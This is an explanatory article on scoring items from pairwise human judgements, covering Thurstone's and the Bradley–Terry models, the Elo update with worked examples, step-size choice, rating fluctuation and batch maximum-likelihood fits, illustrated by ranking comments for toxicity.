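# Elo rating for pairwise human judgements, and how many comparisons it needs as the number of items grows

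## What does it mean to score items from pairwise judgements?

In pairwise comparison, judges choose between two items at a time, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each item. Psychologists developed this method in the 1920s to measure qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting. Chess federations use it to rate players, and AI developers use it to rank language models by which answers people prefer.

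Suppose a research team wants to order 1,000 online comments by toxicity. Judges use a ten-point scale differently, so one may give a six to a comment that another gives an eight. The team therefore shows each judge two comments and asks which is more toxic. After thousands of answers, it has a record of which comment "beat" which, and it wants to use that record to give each comment a score.

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, set up a public competition on nearly this task. The organisers showed 14,000 comments in pairs to expert raters, who marked the more harmful comment in each pair by their own notion of toxicity (Das, Saha and Das, 2022, *Which one is more toxic?*). Absolute toxicity labels are hard to give, partly because people disagree about what counts as toxic, and partly because an annotator who has just read several very toxic comments may label a moderately toxic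 one as clean.

### The latent score and two models of a judgement

The goal is to estimate a latent score for each comment, an unobserved number that the team assumes governs how often the comment wins. The team has to infer these scores from the judges' choices, so it needs a model of how judges choose.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that the same person may judge the same two specimens differently on different occasions. Its model gives each item a fixed scale value. The impression an item makes on a given occasion varies around that value in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the judge picks whichever item made the stronger impression. When two items have nearly equal values, their impressions overlap and the votes split. The majority grows toward unanimity as the values move apart, so its size can be used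 to estimate the distance between them.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone labels Case V, all items have the same spread and the two impressions do not influence each other. The difference between two such draws is again normal, with a spread √2 times as large. If the spread of a single impression serves as the unit of measurement, then

s_i − s_j = 1.414 × x_ij

where s_i and s_j are the scores of items i and j, and x_ij is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of votes below it. Suppose 76% of judges call comment A more toxic than comment B. Tables of the normal curve give x = 0.71, and A sits one unit above B. Thurstone warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test, and it is easy to see why: a sarcastic joke that some readers take as an insult probably has a much wider spread than a plain slur.

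Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim that it measured a real quantity in the mind. According to *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the proportions of votes that enter his law are proportions of similar judgements, not of correct ones. This seems the right reading for toxicity, which has no answer key. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) likewise aims to estimate the average perception among the population of judges.

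The Bradley–Terry model, which carries the names of two statisticians who published it in 1952, replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, a very similar S-shape with a simpler formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model in 1928 for chess tournaments in which the players had not all met equally often. The researchers of the 1950s never cited it, so Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, suspects that they did not know of it. Narimanzadeh and colleagues note that the two curves give virtually equivalent results in practice.

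In the logistic form, the difference between two items' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, the model predicts that A will beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time, even if no judge has compared A with C. A study may therefore not need to judge every pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model replaces the n(n−1)/2 separate win probabilities for n items with n−1 free scores. For the 1,000 comments, that means 999 scores instead of 499,500 probabilities.

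A single score per item cannot represent every pattern of preference. If judges mostly pick A over B, B over C and C over A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. This could happen with toxicity if judges attend to threats in one pair, slurs in the next and the length of the abuse in the third. A fit would still produce three scores, probably close together, and a reader who saw only the scores would think the comments were about equally toxic.

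Arpad Elo developed the Elo system for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960. The World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. The original tables used the normal curve (Elo, 1978, *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*), but the version in common use today adjusts two ratings after each result and uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why only differences count, and only among connected items

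The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so votes can't show whether three comments score 0, 1 and 3 or 100, 101 and 103. Statisticians say that the data identify the scores only up to a constant, which they set by convention, for instance by making all scores sum to zero or by setting one item's score to zero. Chess ratings are in the thousands by convention too. Elo kept 2000 as a reference point because players were used to it, and remarked that only differences on the scale mean anything in terms of probability.

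The toxicity team would therefore get a "most toxic" comment from a thousand polite comments just as surely as from a thousand vile ones. Narimanzadeh and colleagues divide items into two classes by the sign of the rating, which separates those above the average from those below it. This split matches the division between toxic and harmless only if the average comment is on the border. A team that wants an absolute cut-off has to set it using separate judgements, perhaps by including a few reference comments that it has already judged to be just toxic enough to count.

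Missing comparisons cause a worse form of the same problem. The comparison graph has a dot for every comment and a line between any two that some judge has compared. If 500 of the comments are in English and 500 in Finnish, and each judge reads only one of the languages, no line connects the two halves. Judges can put each half in order, but adding 100 to every Finnish score would not change any probability within either language, so the votes cannot determine whether the worst Finnish comment is worse than the mildest English one. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that each connected component of the graph, meaning all the items linked to one another by some path of comparisons, needs its own fixing condition.

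Software may not warn the team that two groups of items have never been compared with each other. Glickman points out that Bayesian methods, which start from an assumed distribution of scores and update it with the results, produce scores even then. The team would get 1,000 scores that appear to share one scale, but the offset between the English and Finnish halves would come from the starting assumption, not from the judgements.

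Bilingual judges could link the Finnish and English scores, but one cross-language judgement is not enough. If one Finnish comment has beaten one English comment and nobody has made any other cross-language choice, raising all the Finnish scores together always makes that win more probable, so the best-fitting Finnish scores rise without limit. The same happens to the score of a comment that wins all its comparisons. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that the maximum-likelihood scores, meaning those that make the observed choices most probable, are finite and unique if and only if, however one splits the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

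### How many pairs there are, and how fast the number grows

Each of N items can be paired with N−1 others. The product N(N−1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N−1)/2 possible pairs. That makes 45 pairs for 10 items, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. At ten seconds a judgement, comparing every pair among 1,000 comments once would take nearly 1,400 hours.

A quantity is O(N²), or "order N squared", if it stays below some fixed multiple of N² once N is large. The notation ignores constant factors and smaller terms, so N(N−1)/2 is O(N²). Strictly, it gives only an upper limit, but people often use it loosely to mean "grows in proportion to". Log-linear growth, O(N log N), replaces N² with N times its logarithm. The base-2 logarithm of N is roughly the number of times you can halve N before reaching 1, which is 3.3 for 10 items, 6.6 for 100, and about 10 for 1,000.

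| N | N log₂ N | N² | Possible pairs, N(N−1)/2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 33 | 100 | 45 |
| 100 | 664 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | 1,000,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 100,000,000 | 49,995,000 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 items multiplies N² by 100 but N log N by only about 13, which is close to the tenfold increase in items. For a large collection, this difference determines whether a study is affordable.

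The table's figures don't give the number of judgements a method would actually need, because O(N log N) leaves out a constant factor. Changing the base of the logarithm changes only that factor, but it moves the figure for 1,000 items from 3,000 (base 10) to 6,908 (natural logarithm) to 9,966 (base 2). The factor in front can matter far more. A method that needed 50 × N log₂ N judgements would need 498,300 for 1,000 comments, almost as many as there are pairs, and for 100 comments it would need almost seven times as many as there are pairs. For 10,000 comments, it would need 6.6 million judgements, compared with 50 million pairs. When Narimanzadeh and colleagues put the random comparisons needed for a constant accuracy at O(N log N), they are describing how that number grows with N, and the number needed at any particular N still depends on the constant.

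### Pairs, comparisons and repeated judgements

People use "the number of comparisons" to mean several different things, which causes much confusion about how much judging is needed. The number of possible pairs depends only on the number of items. It doesn't determine how many of those pairs people must judge, and it doesn't limit the total number of judgements, since a pair can be judged more than once. For example, 10 items form 45 pairs, and a team could collect 900 judgements by judging each pair twenty times.

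How many comparisons are enough depends on what the scores are for. A rough split into two halves needs fewer than a complete order. At a minimum, the comparisons must connect the graph. A chain of 999 comparisons would link all 1,000 comments but would be useless for scoring them, because with one vote per link, Ford's condition fails at every link.

Thurstone's original method also required repeated judgements of each pair. Either one observer compared each pair often enough to yield a proportion, or each member of a group judged every pair once. With twenty judges and 1,000 comments, that comes to almost ten million judgements. If every item has its own score and its own spread, comparing all pairs of n items gives n(n−1)/2 equations for 2n−2 unknowns. The two numbers are equal at four items, and at 1,000 items there are 250 equations for every unknown. The extra equations average out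 noise and let the researcher check whether the model fits, but a study can drop many of them and still solve for the scores.

With a fixed number of judgements, repeating pairs leaves fewer judgements for new ones. Suppose the team can collect 10,000 judgements and chooses its pairs at random. If it judges 10,000 different pairs once each, every comment appears about twenty times, nearly always against a new opponent. If it judges 1,000 pairs ten times each, the average comment is compared with only two others, and about 135 comments never appear at all. The second plan shows directly how much judges disagree about a given pair, but how precisely this measures the distance between the two comments depends on the pair. Thurstone observed that a 99% majority and a 55% majority are not equally reliable evidence of distance. By the formula for the standard error, the 99% pair needs about nine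 times as many judgements as the 55% pair to estimate the distance equally well.

In the Jigsaw data, the number of judged pairs is easy to confuse with the number of judgements. The validation set contained about 30,000 judged pairs, out of the 98 million possible with 14,000 comments. But Das and colleagues also report that a majority vote decided each pair's label, so the raters must have made considerably more than 30,000 judgements. The label also omits the margin of the vote, which Thurstone's model converts into distance between items. A pair that split the raters two to one has the same label as a pair on which they all agreed.

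## How does Elo turn a sequence of judgements into scores?

The Elo system keeps one rating per item, a running estimate of the item's latent score. After each comparison, it moves points from the loser to the winner. It moves more points when the result is an upset than when the ratings already favoured the winner. The toxicity team could do this in a spreadsheet, one judgement at a time.

### The two formulas

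Suppose comments A and B have ratings R_A and R_B. The expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and A's new rating after the judgement is

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is the actual result, 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B. E_A is the probability that A wins, based on the current ratings. K is the step size, the most points a rating can change in one comparison. B's rating changes by the same amount as A's in the opposite direction.

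When A wins, the bracket equals 1 − E_A, the chance that A would have lost. The winner therefore gains K times its chance of losing, which is how *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) states the rule. With K = 32, a comment gains 16 points for beating one with the same rating, 2.9 for beating one rated 400 points lower, and 29.1 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

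If a judge calls two comments equal, S is usually 0.5 for both. A comment rated 1600 that ties with one rated 1500 had an expected result of 0.64, so it loses 4.5 points and the other comment gains them. When judges can declare ties, E_A is A's chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie.

The formulas don't specify how often ties should happen. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) showed that counting a tie as half a point implies that an item with expected score p wins with probability p², ties with probability 2p(1−p) and loses with probability (1−p)². Equal items would then tie half the time. At a gap of 200 points, the higher item would win 57.7% of comparisons, tie 36.5% and lose 5.8%. Real ties can be much rarer. About 20% of English Premier League football matches are draws, according to *Modelling Competitive Sports*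 (2017). Szczecinski and Djebbi therefore propose a variant with an extra parameter for the frequency of draws. A team that keeps the standard rule and gives its judges an "equal" button should read E as an expected score, not as a chance of winning.

When both items have the same K, B loses exactly what A gains, so the mean rating never changes. If every comment starts at 1500, the mean will still be 1500 after a million judgements. Under the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the World Chess Federation, K is 40 for a player new to the list and 10 for one who has reached 2400. A newcomer who beats such a player gains four times what that player loses, so the mean rises. The mean would also no longer be fixed in a study that gave newly added comments a larger K.

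### Four judgements by hand

Three comments, A, B and C, each start at 1500, and K is 32. The judges return four results in this order: A beats B, A beats C, B beats C, C beats A.

**A beats B.** The ratings are equal, so E_A = 0.5. A gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and B loses 16.

**A beats C.** A led C by 16 points before this comparison, so E_A = 1/(1 + 10^(−16/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.912) = 0.523. A gains 32 × (1 − 0.523) = 15.26 points.

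**B beats C.** B has 1484 points and C has 1484.74, so E_B is 0.499. B gains 32 × 0.501 = 16.03 points.

**C beats A.** C trails A by 62.56 points, so E_C = 1/(1 + 10^(62.56/400)) = 1/(1 + 1.434) = 0.411. C gains 32 × 0.589 = 18.85 points.

| Judgement | Winner's expected result | Points moved | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | – | – | 1500.0 | 1500.0 | 1500.0 |
| A beats B | 0.500 | 16.0 | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
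| A beats C | 0.523 | 15.3 | 1531.3 | 1484.0 | 1484.7 |
| B beats C | 0.499 | 16.0 | 1531.3 | 1500.0 | 1468.7 |
| C beats A | 0.411 | 18.9 | 1512.4 | 1500.0 | 1487.6 |

The three ratings still add up to 4500. The last judgement transferred the most points because C won it despite having the lower rating by then. The same four results in another order would have given slightly different ratings, a problem discussed in the next section.

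### What a gap in ratings means

The odds that one item beats another are 10^(gap/400), where the gap is the first item's rating minus the second's. A lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives about 76%. At 400 points the odds are ten to one, or 91%, and at 800 they are a hundred to one. In the example, A finished 24.9 points above C, so A's predicted chance of winning their next comparison is 53.6%.

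*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that items less than 50 points apart are practically tied, and a gap of 50 to 150 points is noticeable but moderate. The higher-rated item has a 57% chance of winning with a 50-point gap and a 70% chance with a 150-point gap. The rule makes sense only after enough judgements for the ratings to spread out. A and C are "practically tied" after four judgements, but they would also be close if A were far more toxic, because four steps of at most 32 points can't produce a wide gap.

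The number 400 comes from chess history. The United States Chess Federation already used classes 200 points wide, and Elo set the standard deviation of a player's performance in a single game equal to one class. On the normal curve, as in Thurstone's Case V, a 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning, or odds of 3.170 to one. This is close to √10 (3.162), so a logistic curve in which 200 points multiply the odds by √10, and 400 points by 10, gives almost the same result. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) also explains the 400 as twice the width of the traditional class. The two curves differ slightly at larger gaps. For a 400-point lead, FIDE's table, which follows the normal curve, gives 92%, while the logistic formula gives 91%.

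Other scales work equally well. Szczecinski and Djebbi note that FIFA, the football federation, divides by 600, so a lead of 100 points means 59% instead of 64%. Readers need to know a study's divisor to interpret a gap in points.

The starting value matters even less, because the formulas use only the differences between scores. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested this on 9,789 items that also had human ratings. Starting every item at 0, 1500 or 3000 gave identical results.

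Elo ratings can also drop the 400 and use the natural units of the Bradley–Terry formula in the previous section. One natural unit is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points. The software that Narimanzadeh and colleagues published uses these units. In the example on PyPI's *An implementation of Elo rating system for use in comparative crowdsourcing tasks*, two items start at 0 with K = 0.15, and one wins twice and then ties. The final ratings are 0.1336 and −0.1336, a gap of about 46 points on the chess scale.

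In the paper by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, the expected-result formula has R_A − R_B in the exponent, which would make the higher-rated item the less likely winner. The software's output in this example matches the usual R_B − R_A, so the printed formula is evidently a mistake.

### Why the update is a gradient step

Elo justified the update by the common-sense argument that a player who does better than expected should gain points. He wrote that the logic was "evident without algebraic demonstration". It can also be demonstrated algebraically, and the demonstration connects Elo ratings to the Bradley–Terry model.

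The log-likelihood of a set of scores is the logarithm of the probability, under the model, of the choices the judges made. Scores that fit those choices better have a higher log-likelihood. To find the best fit, gradient ascent repeatedly adjusts all the scores by a small step in the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest. The stochastic version uses one judgement at a time.

Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, given scores s_A and s_B, and let S be 1 if A won and 0 if B won. For this one judgement, the log-likelihood is

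ℓ = S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)

On the logistic curve, p grows at the rate p(1 − p) as s_A rises. So log p grows at the rate 1 − p, and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p. Putting these together gives

∂ℓ/∂s_A = S(1 − p) − (1 − S)p = S − p

The derivative with respect to s_B is the same with the opposite sign, and the scores of all other items drop out. A step of size η is therefore

s_A′ = s_A + η(S − p), s_B′ = s_B − η(S − p)

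Multiplying the scores by 173.7 converts them to Elo points, and the step becomes the Elo update with K = 173.7η. In machine-learning terms, K is thus a learning rate. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) gives the usual learning rates in chess as about 0.06 to 0.23, which correspond to K = 10 and K = 40. The three-comment example used a rate of 0.18.

*Modelling Competitive Sports* goes through this derivation and also gives a version that uses all the results at once, moving each item in proportion to its actual wins minus its expected wins. FIDE's method falls between the two. It adds up a player's surpluses and shortfalls over a rating period, usually a month, and multiplies the total by K. If the four judgements in the example fell in one such period, the ratings would be 1516, 1500 and 1484, regardless of the order of the results.

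The derivation depends on the logistic curve, which today's version of Elo uses. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that Elo's original normal-curve version is not a gradient step in Thurstone's model. The true gradient has an extra factor that depends on the gap between the two items' scores. This factor is about 1.6 for equal items and 2.4 when the gap is two standard deviations, so the original rule changes scores too little for lopsided pairs relative to even ones.

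### How large a step to take

Elo thought of K as a weight in an average of old and new results. In his derivation, K is 800 divided by the number of games the old rating is assumed to summarise. K = 32 therefore treats every existing rating as if it summarised 25 games, and K = 10 as if it summarised 80, so older results gradually count for less. Chess ratings need this because players improve and decline. The toxicity of a comment, as the average judge sees it, should hardly change during a study, so the team has less reason to discount its early judgements.

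A smaller K averages out noise, so a single careless judgement distorts the ratings less, but the ratings move more slowly and need more judgements. Published choices vary. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), in which people compare the answers of speech models, used K = 4 to limit the influence of noisy judgements. *FaST* (2025), in which a language model compares methods of personalising answers, used K = 16, and *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), in which language models make moral choices between pairs, used K = 32. The last column of the table shows the effect of each choice when two items start with equal ratings and one wins every time.

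| Source | Starting rating | K | K as a learning rate | Straight wins to open a 200-point gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *MTalk-Bench* | 1000 | 4 | 0.023 | 72 |
| *FaST* | 1500 | 16 | 0.092 | 18 |
| PyPI example | 0 | 26 (0.15 in natural units) | 0.150 | 11 |
| *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* | 1000 | 32 | 0.184 | 9 |

K = 4 works for a benchmark with a handful of models and thousands of votes, but it is too small for the toxicity team, at least in one pass through its data. If the team spreads 10,000 judgements over 1,000 comments, each comment appears about twenty times. With K = 4, a comment that won all twenty comparisons would gain only about 40 points, which would suggest a 56% chance of beating an average comment.

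The choice of K may matter less if only the ranking counts. In the test on 9,789 items, the researchers varied the step size, the divisor, the starting value and the order of the judgements, and Elo always ranked between 78.0% and 79.0% of pairs the same way as the human ratings. But that measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which K strongly affects in a short run, so K needs more care in a study that reports win chances.

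One compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them. In its experiments, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* makes the learning rate proportional to the square root of N/(t + b), where t is the number of comparisons so far and b is a constant that keeps the early steps from being too large. Late in the run, the learning rate halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

### Going over the same judgements again

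Once all the judgements are collected, a team can also run Elo over them more than once, which Narimanzadeh and colleagues often found helpful in practice. They process all the comparisons in random order and repeat until the ratings reach an equilibrium. Engineers reuse data in the same way when training neural networks, and call each pass an epoch.

In the three-comment example, the ratings after one pass were 1512.4, 1500.0 and 1487.6. A second pass over the same four judgements in the same order, starting from those ratings, gives 1522.2, 1500.1 and 1477.7. After about thirty passes, the ratings at the end of each pass settle at roughly 1561, 1501 and 1438. The ratings were close after the first pass mostly because the updates stopped early. With the extra passes, the gap between A and C grows from 25 points to 124, and the implied chance that A beats C rises from 54% to 67%.

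Even then, the ratings keep moving within each pass. A climbs to nearly 1585 after its two wins and drops back to 1561 after its loss, because K is fixed and a judgement's weight doesn't shrink however often Elo has processed it. A batch fit of the four judgements puts A at about 1573, near the middle of this range. Averaging the ratings over the late steps, instead of keeping only the last ones, removes much of the swing. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove their accuracy guarantee for such an average, taken after an initial settling period, but they assume a stream of new results and cap the ratings.

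Repeated passes extract more from the judgements but add no new ones. After thirty passes over four judgements, the team still has only four, and any mistake among them has been counted thirty times.

Extra passes over the data can also do harm when items have few comparisons. Suppose two comments have been compared only with each other, and only once. With K = 32, one pass puts them 32 points apart. The gap exceeds 600 points after 100 passes and 1,000 points after 1,000 passes. Ford's condition fails here, so no finite gap fits best, and the gap depends on the number of passes. If some ratings are still climbing when the rest have settled, those items need more comparisons rather than more passes.

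### From ratings to yes/no labels

Many projects need a final label, such as toxic or not toxic. Narimanzadeh and colleagues can label items by the sign of the rating because every item starts at zero and the mean stays at zero. An item's rating also gives its chance of beating a hypothetical average item. On the chess scale, a comment 100 points above the mean would win 64% of such comparisons.

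A cut at the mean can split the items unevenly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 comments are mild and have ratings near 1470, while 100 are vile and have ratings near 1770. A cut at the mean, 1500, labels only the 100 vile comments as toxic. A cut at the median would label 500 comments as toxic, 400 of them mild. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cut at zero in their simulations, where the true scores followed a normal curve around zero and the mean and median nearly coincided. They cut their human data at the median, which fixes the share of positive labels at one half in advance.

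Either cut ignores how far a score is from the cutoff. In the three-comment example, B won once, lost once and finished at 1500.03. The rule gives it the same label as A because its score is 0.03 points above 1500.

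## Does the order of judgements matter, and when is a batch fit better?

Each Elo update depends on the current ratings, so the same judgements can produce different scores if they are processed in a different order. A batch fit avoids this by estimating all the scores at once from all the judgements. The three-comment example shows how much the two methods' scores can differ.

### The same four judgements in reverse

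In the original order, A beat B, A beat C, B beat C, and C beat A. The final ratings for A, B and C were 1512.4, 1500.0 and 1487.6. In reverse order, C's win over A comes first, when both comments have 1500 points, so it transfers 16 points. In the original order it transferred 18.9, because A was rated higher than C by then. A then wins its two remaining comparisons against slightly higher-rated comments and gains 16.7 points from each. The final ratings are 1517.4, 1500.0 and 1482.6.

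The maximum-likelihood fit of the same four results rates comments A, B and C at about 1573, 1500 and 1427. A and C split their two comparisons, but the fit gives A a 70% chance of beating C because A also beat B and B beat C.

| Method | A | B | C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elo, original order | 1512 | 1500 | 1488 | 54% |
| Elo, reverse order | 1517 | 1500 | 1483 | 55% |
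| Elo, average of all 24 orders | 1515 | 1500 | 1485 | 54% |
| Elo, original order, thirty passes | 1561 | 1501 | 1438 | 67% |
| Elo, reverse order, thirty passes | 1585 | 1499 | 1416 | 73% |
| Batch fit | 1573 | 1500 | 1427 | 70% |

Reversing the order changes the gap between A and C by only 10 points, but after one pass in either direction the gap is still more than 100 points below the batch fit's 146. Averaging over all 24 possible orders removes the dependence on order but leaves the gap at 30 points. Going over the judgements thirty times brings the gap much closer to 146, but the order then matters more. The gap is 124 points if every pass ends with A's loss, and 170 if every pass ends with A's two wins.

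### Why the ratings never settle

More judgements bring Elo ratings closer to the latent scores, but with a fixed K the ratings never stop moving. Even if every rating were exactly right, the next judgement between two equal items would move each of them by K/2 points, which is 16 points with K = 32. Later judgements tend to push the ratings back, but they also add new errors.

A short calculation shows where the two effects balance. Take two items, and measure their scores in natural units, with learning rate η = K/173.7. Each judgement changes the gap between them by 2η(S − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins and S is 1 or 0. The randomness of S adds 4η²p(1 − p) to the variance of the gap. If the gap is already off by some amount d, the update also pulls it back by about 2ηp(1 − p)d on average, which removes a share of about 4ηp(1 − p) of the existing variance. Setting the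 two equal gives

variance of the gap ≈ η

In Elo points, the standard deviation is about √(173.7 × K). The same approximation holds for any two items in a larger, randomly paired set if K is small and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The table also shows how many comparisons against evenly matched opponents it takes to remove about 63% of the starting error in an item's rating.

| K | Long-run standard deviation of a gap, in points | Comparisons per item to remove 63% of the starting error |
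|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 26 | 174 |
| 8 | 37 | 87 |
| 16 | 53 | 43 |
| 32 | 75 | 22 |
| 64 | 105 | 11 |

With K = 32, two comments whose true scores are 50 points apart will be in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, no matter how many judgements the team collects. With K = 4, this falls to about 3%, but a comment's score would still be close to its starting value after only twenty comparisons.

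Cortez and Tossounian (2026) prove more general versions of this in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*. They show that the ratings approach a stationary distribution, a fixed pattern of fluctuation, instead of a fixed point, and that the influence of the starting ratings dies away exponentially. In that distribution, the average absolute error per item is at most a constant times √K, provided K is small enough. The constant depends on the most extreme true score but not on the number of items. This upper bound halves when K falls to a quarter, the same pattern as in the table. Their simulations suggest that the error itself is proportional to √K when K is small, but not when K is large.

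Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti separate the error into variance and bias. Variance measures how much a rating fluctuates around its own long-run average, and bias is the distance from that average to the true score. Averaged over n items, their limits are

squared bias ≤ 4e^(4M) η/(λn), variance ≤ 3e^(2M) η/(λn)

M is the largest absolute score the model allows, in natural units. The spectral gap λ measures how quickly information spreads through the comparison graph, and λn is close to 2 when pairs are random. Both limits are proportional to the step size. This fits Cortez and Tossounian's result, because an error proportional to √K has a square proportional to K.

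The limits are too loose to predict the error in a particular study. For example, if all scores are within 174 points of the mean (M = 1), pairing is random and K = 32, the variance limit is about 2, but a rating confined to that range can't have a variance above 1.

The bias arises because the logistic curve flattens as the rating gap grows. A swing that widens the gap therefore changes the predicted win chance less than an equal swing that narrows it. In the long run the predicted chances must be right on average, or the updates would keep pushing the ratings one way, so the average gap ends up slightly too wide. For two items, the excess is about K(p − ½) points. With K = 32, a true gap of 200 points averages about 208, a bias much smaller than the 75-point fluctuation.

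### Smaller steps, averages and shuffles

A smaller K reduces both the fluctuation and the bias, and the shrinking step size described in the previous section does so without slowing the early updates.

Averaging the ratings over the later part of a run also reduces the fluctuation, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the long-run average is slightly wrong. The error guarantee that Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove for averaged ratings therefore has one term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another, proportional to η, that doesn't. A longer study also needs a smaller K for its ratings to keep improving.

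A third remedy is to shuffle the judgements many times, run Elo on each order and average the results. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on simulated contests between two language models. They generated 1,000 outcomes and reordered them up to 10,000 times, starting both models at 1400 each time. When one model won 60% of comparisons or more, a single order gave stable ratings. When the win rate was close to 50%, the two models' ratings often crossed, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging over more than about 100 orders stabilised the ratings. This agrees with the calculation above, since a 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 35 points, less than half the long-run standard deviation at K = 32. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* follows their advice and averages over many orders.

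Shuffling doesn't help when K is too small for the amount of data. In another experiment, Boubdir and colleagues simulated three models, with A beating B 75% of the time and B beating C 51% of the time. With K = 1, the average ratings over 100 orders were 1343 for B and 1361 for C, wrongly putting C ahead. With K = 16, they were 1341 for B and 1333 for C, which correctly put B ahead. B probably fell quickly because it kept losing to A, while C fell only as its results against B became worse than the ratings predicted, and the K = 1 run ended before C had dropped below B. Every order had the same problem, so averaging them couldn't solve it.

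### Fitting all the judgements at once

A batch fit finds the scores with the highest log-likelihood for all the judgements together. The calculation is easier with strengths than with scores, where an item's strength π is the exponential of its score in natural units. In these terms, item i beats item j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). If W_ij is the number of times i beat j, and m_ij is the number of times judges compared them, the log-likelihood is the sum, over all pairs, of

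W_ij log π_i + W_ji log π_j − m_ij log(π_i + π_j)

This expression contains only totals, so the order of the judgements has no effect. At its maximum, every item's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts given its opponents. In the example, A has a 60.3% chance of winning its one comparison with B and a 69.8% chance of winning each of its two comparisons with C. These add up to two expected wins, and A has two actual wins.

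No simple formula gives the best strengths directly, but a short iteration finds them. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, use one that they credit to the statistician David Hunter. Leaving out a small stabilising term, it replaces each strength by

new π_i = W_i / Σ_j [m_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

where W_i is the item's total number of wins and the sum runs over its opponents. Each round uses the strengths from the round before and never lowers the likelihood. The computer repeats the rounds until the strengths stop changing, and rescales them as it goes, since only their ratios matter.

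In the example, every comment starts with a strength of 1. A has two wins, one comparison with B and two with C, so its new strength is 2/(1/2 + 2/2) = 1.33. B has one win from two comparisons and stays at 1. C has one win from three and drops to 0.67. After rescaling and conversion to Elo points, this round gives ratings of 1557 for A, 1507 for B and 1436 for C. Three rounds give 1571, 1502 and 1427, which are within 2 points of the final ratings.

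A comment that has lost every comparison breaks Ford's condition, and the iteration would give it a strength of zero. Haak and Schaer add 0.000001 to the numerator and denominator of the fraction to keep every strength positive, but the resulting score can be unrealistically low. A comment that lost all twenty of its comparisons to average opponents would finish about 2,900 points below them, compared with about 218 points below after one pass of Elo with K = 32. This does not harm a ranking, because the comment is at the bottom either way. To estimate win probabilities, the team would need a stronger constraint, such as a starting assumption that very large gaps are unlikely.

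### How much the batch fit improves the scores

Haak and Schaer compared Elo with the Bradley–Terry model on simulated judgements. They created sets of 1,000 texts with known bias scores from 1 to 1,000, which were spread evenly, split into two clusters, or bunched around the middle. A simulated judge picked the more biased text 80% of the time when the scores were 90 apart, and at most 99% of the time when they were far apart. In some runs, the judge also misread 50 or 200 of the texts by 200 points. The researchers tried several ways of choosing comparisons, ran Elo with K = 32, fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the same results, and measured how well each set of scores reproduced the true ranking.

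The batch fit beat Elo for every method of comparison and in every simulated dataset. The simulated judge's error rate followed a different curve from the Bradley–Terry model's, so the simulation wasn't built to favour the batch fit.

One reason for the advantage is that Elo values a win by the opponent's rating at the time. In the first round, every text has 1500 points, so beating the most biased text in the collection earns the same 16 points as beating the mildest one. Elo never revises that award. A batch fit values the early win using all the data on the opponent, including later results. In the study's basic design, each text has 24 comparisons, so a large share of Elo's updates use ratings that are still far from their final values.

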